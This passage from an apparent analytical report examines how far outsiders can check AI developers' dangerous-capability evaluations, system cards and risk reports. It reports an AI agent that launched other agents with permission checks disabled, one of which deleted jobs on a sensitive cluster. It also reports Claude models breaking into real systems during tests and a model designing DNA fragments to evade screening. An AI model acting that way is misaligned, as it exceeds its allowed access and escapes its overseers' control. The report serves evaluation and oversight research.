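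The usual signs of poor method did not explain the difference. Manufacturers' studies assigned patients to treatments at random about as well as the others, and did better at hiding from participants and staff who was receiving which treatment. Bias may have entered through choices that standard checklists miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. If AI evaluations are similar, an outsider could check that a developer ran each test correctly and still miss the distortion.

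Readers cannot use these figures to correct an AI developer's results. The clearest findings concern a product's benefits, while dangerous-capability tests concern hazards. For harms, the estimated ratio was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference. Medical researchers could also compare thousands of studies with different sponsors, whereas few outsiders have tested the same AI models with the same access.

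In one respect, AI developers also have a weaker incentive than drug companies to test carefully. A careless drug trial may fail to show that the drug works, which hurts the company, whereas an AI developer that makes little effort to draw out a dangerous ability is likely to get a reassuring result.

### Unfavourable facts that developers have published

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a long failure in its protection against biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that should block dangerous biology requests did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of them had not gone through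 screening that could have stopped even a would-be weapon-maker with only basic training.

The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic had a model search the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the failure had raised the real-world risk, but said it now considered other undiscovered failures more likely than before.

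Anthropic also corrected its previous Risk Report, which had not considered these platforms. In February it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says the risk at that time was low, one step higher.

The same report contains other embarrassing incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blogger Mowshowitz, describes an AI agent that started other agents with permission checks switched off. One of those agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and Anthropic learned of the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading this one, because Anthropic had volunteered so much information.

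These disclosures are evidence against the idea that developers publish only what flatters them, but they mostly concern safeguards and accidents. They do not show whether the company tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous ability, or whether it set a threshold at the right level. Outsiders also cannot compare them with anything Anthropic left out.

One omission is known because Anthropic let its own model, Claude, review the draft. The Next Web reports that Claude, which had access to internal documents and messages, wrote that the section it reviewed was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Its review also objected that Anthropic had removed an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fixing the problems. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer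 of Anthropic, but these criticisms did not serve the company's interests.

### Reputation, staff and legal exposure

Public criticism can change a developer's behaviour quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the system downgraded certain requests without telling the users affected. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company reversed course within two days. Critics were able to object because Anthropic had described the original safeguard in the model's system card. A system card is much less likely to reveal that a developer made little effort on a biology test.

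Competitors' disclosures can also affect what a developer reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Members of Congress pointed out in a letter from Rep. Casar's office that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's disclosure apparently prompted Anthropic's, but the delay also shows that problems can go unreported because the developer hasn't looked for them.

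Employees may be a stronger check, because they can compare the published account with what they know. Anthropic promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them. Until July 2026 it had promised the reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it narrowed this to protect very sensitive information. It also promises to let staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Some employees do speak out. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public.

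The law mainly deters false statements. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Investors who buy a company's shares can also sue it for misleading them. These penalties make it risky to invent a test result. They do much less to deter a company from stopping tests early or choosing the more reassuring reading of an ambiguous result, because it can defend either choice as an honest judgement. Employees are also more likely to blow the whistle on a false number than on a debatable opinion.

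### Bias, haste or immature science

No published study appears to have separated the effect of developers' interests from the effects of haste and immature methods. They are hard to separate because all three tend to produce low scores. A team may stop trying to improve the model's performance because it wants a reassuring answer, because the release date is next week, or because it doesn't know a better technique.

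Haste has weakened some of the evidence developers report. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Immature science has also contributed. Anthropic says its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence provided little information about overall risk.

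Researchers could look for bias by comparing how hard a developer works on different tests of the same model. Haste and ignorance should lower its scores on commercial benchmarks as well as on dangerous-capability tests. If outside experts could improve the dangerous-capability scores much more than the commercial ones, the developer's interests would be a likelier explanation for the low scores. The RE-Bench discrepancy covers only the dangerous-capability side of this comparison, because nobody measured whether METR could have improved Claude's commercial scores by as much.

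A stronger experiment would give several teams the same model, time and computing power, and pay some of them more if they found the model safe. Any consistent difference between the two groups' results would come from the payment. The experiment would still not show how biased a particular company's system card is, because careers and shareholdings may influence employees differently from a bonus in an experiment.

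## Can a reader check what a system card says?

A careful reader can check some of the steps between a test score and a developer's conclusion, but usually not the last one, because developers rarely publish what result would have changed their decision. The best system cards of 2026 describe their tests more fully than those of spring 2025. However, developers have released some models without a card, and they publish little about models that only their own staff use.

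### What a reader needs

The most detailed list of what to look for comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 outside experts, some at AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting the fuller one. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper. The standard grades only the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to recognize its flaws.

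Many of the criteria concern how the developer ran the test. Readers need a sample question and answer to judge how hard the test is and how closely it resembles a step in making a weapon. They need to know whether the developer tested the released version of the model and whether the safeguards were on. They also need the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing limits. Without these, they can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the capability or that the developer didn't try hard enough to draw it out.

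Other criteria help readers interpret the score. A confidence interval and the number of runs show whether a gap between two models' scores could be due to chance. For a human baseline, readers need to know how many people took the test, how qualified they were, how long they had and how much they were paid, because a rushed or unmotivated group makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The most important detail about a safety decision is the score that would have changed it. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer must test further. McCaslin and colleagues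 want developers to register these threshold scores with an outside body before testing, so that readers can tell if the developer later changes them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how much can depend on one detail of how a test is reported. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, the same as its earlier model o1. It said that the model picked one answer from a list, and it gave a human score for comparison. It did not give a labelled confidence interval, a sample question or a full account of elicitation, and it did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

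SecureBio recommends a virology test format in which the model must find every correct answer without knowing how many there are. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's o3 report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, because the report used an easier format, on which scores had probably reached their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have cited it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

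### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and two colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of them scored every criterion independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. For Gemini, only one person did the first scoring. The reviewers sent the results to each company's safety team for comment. All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM, but the companies had published their reports before it existed, so they could not have tailored the reports to it.

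| Report | Criteria at least partly met | A detail it gave | A detail it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA; 8 of 22 for long-form biorisk questions | A clear note that OpenAI had made ProtocolQA open-ended | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Thresholds for individual tests | What kind of tasks its 33 private weapons questions involved |
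| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | Human scores |

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test. Even so, it makes the model look much more capable than Google DeepMind's own chart.

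Of the 23 STREAM criteria in the tally, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were met in full, so each company could have improved its reporting by copying its rivals. No report met the other seven, even in part. None of the reports gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

### How far the 2026 cards closed the gaps

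Anthropic used the same virology test for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The model scored 0.58.

| What a reader needs | What the biology section of the card gives |
|---|---|
| Sample question | None |
| Size and format of the test | Multiple choice with images; no number of questions |
| Version tested | Two conflicting statements |
| Elicitation | A note that the test now supports different effort settings, but not which one Anthropic used |
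| Human baseline | An expert average of 0.221; no number of experts or time limit |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval on a chart; no number of runs |
| Score that would change the decision | A mark for "notable" performance, but no score that would change the classification |

In its summary, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot of the model. But two pages later it says that several scores on the tests for known weapons came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, and it doesn't identify which scores.

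A reader who notices a problem in a system card needs somewhere to report it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on reporting AI evaluations and proposes that developers name a team responsible for answering challenges and publish deadlines for its replies.

The card is a clear improvement in other respects. Anthropic had recently updated the virology test, so it published scores for two earlier models on both versions. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Readers can see from this that a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

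Anthropic also describes its newer tests much better than its older ones. In one newer test, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences and designs better sequences. Anthropic states that 57 people had taken the test and were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, and that the model made eight attempts with a limit of one million tokens. It also gives two marks in advance, the 75th percentile and the top of the human scores.

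Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark and the mark on the other automated test relevant to novel weapons, but Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold for such weapons. It describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a low score would have been reassuring but a high one doesn't prove much. A reader therefore can't tell what would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had reached the threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, says that the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on scores that rule a capability in or out and more on overall judgement.

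Readers can check even less of the conclusion about automated research. Anthropic skipped its automated research tests for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied partly on internal measures of research speed, many of which it had removed from the public version of its Risk Report, and on examples of the model's mistakes, none of which it quotes.

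OpenAI's system cards have also become more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the GPT-5.5 card gives the number of questions in several biology tests and the number of experts behind two of the baselines. For the tests most relevant to its Critical level, OpenAI also set numerical thresholds beforehand and judged the model against them. The GPT-5.6 card shows how scores change as the model spends more effort on a problem, which tells readers much more about elicitation than a single score would.

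OpenAI's cards also change after publication. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the card's alignment section to warn that finding no failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. A dated change log records the addition, but anyone who read the card only on release day missed this important warning.

Reporting has got worse in places. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, and suggested that the card overstates how far outsiders can verify its claims. Fully scoring the 2026 cards against STREAM might show a different balance of gains and losses.

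### Late and missing reports

In early 2025, OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A Google spokesperson said on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) found that it had not appeared a week later. On April 14, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it did not plan to publish a card because the model was "not a frontier model", according to Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report*. That explanation is reasonable if the model is weaker than ones OpenAI has already tested, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

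xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. It said that it had tested the model internally, but Fortune (2025) reported that it gave no details. By April 2026 its practice had improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Meta improved too. It had not described its weapons tests for Llama 4, but its report on Muse Spark covers chemical and biological testing at length and warns that some scores are lower bounds because the model had no external tools. The Future of Life Institute still found no mention of biological or chemical testing from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral for the models it reviewed in mid-2026.

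A developer can also publish a card for one model and none for a stronger one. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for biological research and several other risky tasks. It describes GPT-5.2 Pro as an earlier case, in which the leading model for some biology tasks was probably available for about two months without published safety results. OpenAI may have run the tests in both cases, but the public has no results to examine.

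The public knows least about models that a company uses only internally. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' testing only for models they have released, because companies disclose too little about the others. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so a developer can use a model internally for months before it has to publish a summary.

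Some companies choose to publish earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic released a full card for Claude Mythos Preview, including two biology uplift trials, although it withheld the model from general release. OpenAI discussed the hacking ability of Astra before its launch but left the details of its tests for the system card.

### Cotra's case for publishing evidence first

Independent auditors could in principle make up for thin public reporting by checking the company's claims against its private evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that talk of auditing is premature. The essay is mainly about the risk that humanity loses control of AI.

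Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 is "not close to substituting" for its research staff has this weakness. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic's staff believe it, but would have no agreed result to compare it with. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

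Publication would also let companies copy each other's safety methods that work, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. It would bring in scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less from fast development than company employees. And it would let outsiders tell a competent evaluator from a lenient one.

The best argument against relying only on confidential audits is that nobody else can judge the work if the auditor publishes only a verdict. The auditor can still verify a precise claim from private evidence without publishing it. Cotra accepts that full disclosure is impossible. METR's report on an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included an appendix on methods but not METR's prompts or code.

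### What developers could release safely

Cotra's argument is harder to apply to biology, where the evidence can be dangerous. A tester can use a model's answer to judge how well it fixes a pathogen protocol, but a weapon-maker could use the same answer to fix the protocol. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold instructions for acquiring weapons, critical steps in an attack and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

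Publishing a test can also ruin it, because later models may be trained on the answers. Anthropic is confident that Mythos 5.1 was not trained on the answers to its RNA test, because the sequences are unpublished.

These are good reasons to keep most questions and answers secret, but they don't justify many of the other omissions. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing the number of questions, the confidence interval, the experts' time limit, the exact version of the model or the score that would have changed the developer's decision. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that companies may weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't reduce the decision to a formula, but suggest that they publish an indicative set of results in advance, which they could later revise with an explanation.

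Developers could also publish one sample question per test, which carries a much lower risk of contamination than publishing every question. McCaslin and colleagues give an example with the pathogen, genes and laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of task it is, how long the answer is and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test.

For details that are too dangerous to publish even in part, STREAM gives credit if the developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. This protects the information, but readers have to trust both the independent body and the developer to present that body's findings fairly. SecureBio tries to keep its findings from being taken out of context by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate.

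## Do outside tests of the same models agree with the developers?

When outsiders test a model on the same kind of task as its developer did, they usually find about the same ability. The best evidence is on hacking. A British government team confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was a clear advance, as Anthropic had said. An independent review then found strong support for one half of Anthropic's claim and much weaker support for the other. In biology and autonomy, outsiders and developers have rarely run the same experiment, so their results can seem to conflict when they tested different things.

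### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It restricted the model to selected companies and open-source developers under Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before attackers had similar models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, then write code to exploit them. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

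The team gave the model a program's source code in an isolated container and asked it to find a vulnerability. Different copies of the model focused on different files, and another copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

The clearest comparison with an earlier model used flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's system card gives two reasons to read that number cautiously: the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attack, and almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models.

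Anthropic's largest claim, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, was the hardest to check. More than 99% of the model's findings were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. Anthropic's security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic sends these reviewers the most severe findings, so the 198 may not be typical.

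For some undisclosed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report and promised to release the report later. A matching fingerprint will prove that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw is serious.

### How the government tests and Epoch AI's review compared

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on its own tasks before the model's release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also ran The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

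This gap between the two models is much smaller than the one in Anthropic's Firefox test because the institute's average counts every completed step, including early ones such as exploring the network. The Firefox figure counts only working exploits, which Opus 4.6 could almost never produce.

The institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it and faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. According to Anthropic's card, an unnamed outside tester also found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

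The AI Security Institute later received a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this snapshot finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the older snapshot had not finished, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the older snapshot.

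That similarity helps to explain a public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the argument in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that some sceptics were relying on tests of the older snapshot, which was close to GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing's partners had received the stronger version. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show how far apart the models were.

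Epoch AI had no special access to the model. It combined public results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. On the combined scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some scores came from developers' own system cards, so the review was only partly independent. Anthropic wrote one of the four benchmarks that contributed most to the jump, and the AI Security Institute wrote another.

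Epoch AI could not confirm a similar jump in finding flaws, because no benchmark for this skill left room for higher scores. It looked instead at publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations. The number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on the search.

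People who used Mythos Preview gave mixed reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received five findings, of which one was a low-severity flaw and four were false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools they had already used. Curl was a particularly hard test, because the maintainers had probably already used those tools to find and fix most of the easier flaws.

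Anthropic's own data may answer the question Epoch AI left open. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and two older models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The older models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. At the severe end, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, while the older models took control of none.

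These results support Epoch AI's distinction between a large gain in exploiting flaws and a smaller gain in finding them. Every model had the same number of runs, which is not true of the count of recorded vulnerabilities. But the models may have used different amounts of computing per run, and no outsider appears to have repeated the comparison.

### Biology: a laboratory trial and written ones

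Anthropic and Hong et al. have both tested whether models help people produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Anthropic's trials used slightly later models and a very different design.

| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | Groups of 6 to 12 PhD-level biologists |
| Task | Laboratory work with a harmless virus | A written protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA |
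| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | 16 hours |
| Models | Mid-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 | Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
| Main result | 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without finished the core tasks | An average of 5.6, 6.6 and 4.3 critical errors respectively, out of a possible 18 |

Anthropic found that biologists using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than biologists with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in who finished. These findings are compatible because a better plan is useful only to somebody who can carry it out, and Anthropic's participants already had the training that Hong's lacked. Nobody in Anthropic's trial wrote a complete protocol. Even the best one had two critical errors, either of which would have made the whole procedure fail.

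Anthropic's groups were too small to rank similar models reliably. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than people using the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.6 group had three days to complete the task instead of four.

The laboratory trial was larger, but it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish.

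In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with access to models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with access succeeded about six days sooner. Models were much less helpful for assembling DNA, often suggesting incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was too uncertain to rule out significant help from the models, so the null result doesn't show that Anthropic was too cautious in releasing Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, under stricter safeguards.

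The trial was also not designed to find the most a model could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using models and no specialised software. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began.

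### What the null result implies for later models

The null result can't show that a 2026 model is safe. Wrong DNA sequences are the model's error, so a later model could get them right even if its users were no more skilled in the laboratory. On Anthropic's test of a related skill, designing RNA sequences, Mythos Preview's average score was higher than those of three-quarters of the human participants. That test didn't involve assembling DNA, so it is only weak evidence that the main obstacle in the trial has become smaller.

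More than half of the trial's internet-only group managed cell culture, which makes the trial less reassuring even about the models it tested. Biologists often argue that novices can't learn laboratory skills from text, and cell culture was supposed to be a good example. If hands-on skill is less of a barrier than experts assumed, correct instructions matter more, and better models can provide them.

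Later studies can still use the measured success rate for novices without AI as a baseline. The result also shows that these studies will need either many more participants or outcomes that count partial progress.

### SecureBio's tests inside system cards

Developers' biology results often come from tests that SecureBio wrote. Anthropic used three in its card for Mythos Preview: the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of getting DNA orders past safety screening, and long-form virology tasks that SecureBio helped develop. The model scored 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.483 for Opus 4.6. On the screening test, it could design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly or fragments that evaded screening, but it could not reliably design fragments that did both.

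When outsiders write the test questions, it is harder for a developer to choose ones that make its model look good. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, so the scores don't independently confirm its elicitation or grading. Anthropic also decides which tests stay in the card. It dropped SecureBio's "creative biology" questions from this card, saying that its own red-teaming had superseded them and that they had played only a very limited role in earlier decisions.

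The card's results diverge in the same way as the laboratory trial's. Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times the experts' average on the virology test, but biologists who used it wrote much worse protocols than that score alone would suggest, with more than four critical errors in a typical one.

SecureBio provides stronger evidence when it runs the tests itself. Its pre-release report on GPT-6.2 Astra found no distinct step up in biological capability. OpenAI left the model in its High category for biology, so the two assessments agree. But that category is wide enough that a model could improve a good deal without leaving it. Gray Swan's public tracker can't show whether Astra improved, because its biology benchmark measures how well safeguards resist attack.

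### Autonomy: long tasks and poor judgement

METR measures a model's autonomy by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives METR's latest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

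The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR usually treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact difficulty, although people vary widely and some fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

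METR's other tasks help to explain how a horizon of about a working week is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for its researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Setting up a good experiment is a large part of research, so METR's results support Anthropic's claim about what its models lacked.

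An outside group and Anthropic found similar weaknesses in Mythos Preview. The group, which Anthropic's card doesn't name, gave an early snapshot of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of five key insights, work that would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The test allowed little time for experiments, so Mythos Preview's score is a lower bound. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. In an Anthropic survey of 18 people, respondents also criticised the model's research taste and its checking of its own work, and only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher.

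OpenAI and Google have published time horizons for real work inside their companies that are much shorter than METR-style horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These METR-style figures are projections from the models' scores on a general index of capability, not measurements by METR, so part of the gap could come from errors in the projection.

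Much of the gap between the developers' internal figures and outside benchmark results probably arises because they measure different things. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, while company work depends on unwritten knowledge and other people's decisions. The internal figures may therefore be a better guide to how much research a model can take over. But only the companies can see which tasks they counted and what they accepted as success, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

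### Whether AI caused Anthropic to speed up

Anthropic and METR have both examined Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities, and they explain its faster rise differently. In April, Anthropic found that the index had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. It attributed the change to advances by human researchers. In November, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence for this.

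METR's estimate covers a longer period and later models, so both could be right. Anthropic says its most direct evidence for crediting people with the advances came from interviews with those who made them. It says it can't publish the details because the research is sensitive.

Staff estimates are weak evidence on this question. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that this was far too little to double its overall progress. But people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview affects productivity.

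### What outsiders could confirm, correct or only repeat

Outside testers have been best able to confirm that a model can complete a difficult task when they have the model, their own version of the task and an automatic way to score it. The AI Security Institute saw Mythos Preview take over a simulated network without having to trust Anthropic's account of the model, but it depended on Anthropic to provide the right snapshot of the model.

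Outside researchers have also corrected developers' comparisons and explanations without special access. SecureBio's preferred format for its virology test revealed an improvement from o1 to o3 that did not appear in OpenAI's easier format. Epoch AI showed that higher spending could explain much of the increase in recorded software flaws. Neither correction meant that the developer's published numbers were false.

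Outsiders can't check claims that rest on facts inside the company. In April, nobody outside Anthropic could count the thousands of flaws it had not disclosed, and readers still can't tell which of its research advances came from people. They also can't verify its judgement that Mythos Preview could not replace senior researchers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer based that judgement on talking to employees and observing their work, and the company says this basis is hard to make clear to others.

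## What have reviewers found in developers' private evidence?

Outside reviewers can check some of a developer's claims about its internal work if the developer shares its written argument and some of the unpublished records behind it. The reviewers then judge whether the conclusion follows. METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence this way several times since 2025. In four of these reviews, it agreed that the risk was low but often found that Anthropic's argument didn't fully support that conclusion. In November 2026, METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold that the company said they had not reached.

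### How a review differs from a test

The AI Security Institute saw Mythos Preview take over a simulated network in its own test. This confirmed that the model's hacking ability was real, but it didn't show whether Anthropic had drawn the right conclusion from its own results. A reviewer of a developer's private evidence can notice that correct numbers don't support the conclusion, that a survey left out the most important answer, or that the public text is worded more confidently than the private one.

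A review's weakness is that the developer supplies the material. A reviewer can ask for more, but won't know to ask about a record nobody has mentioned, and usually can't repeat the underlying measurements.

For each major claim, METR asks whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself believes it. METR can therefore accept a claim while criticising the argument for it. It labels a problem "critical" only if that problem would make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It found no critical problems in its first three reviews.

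### The 2025 pilot

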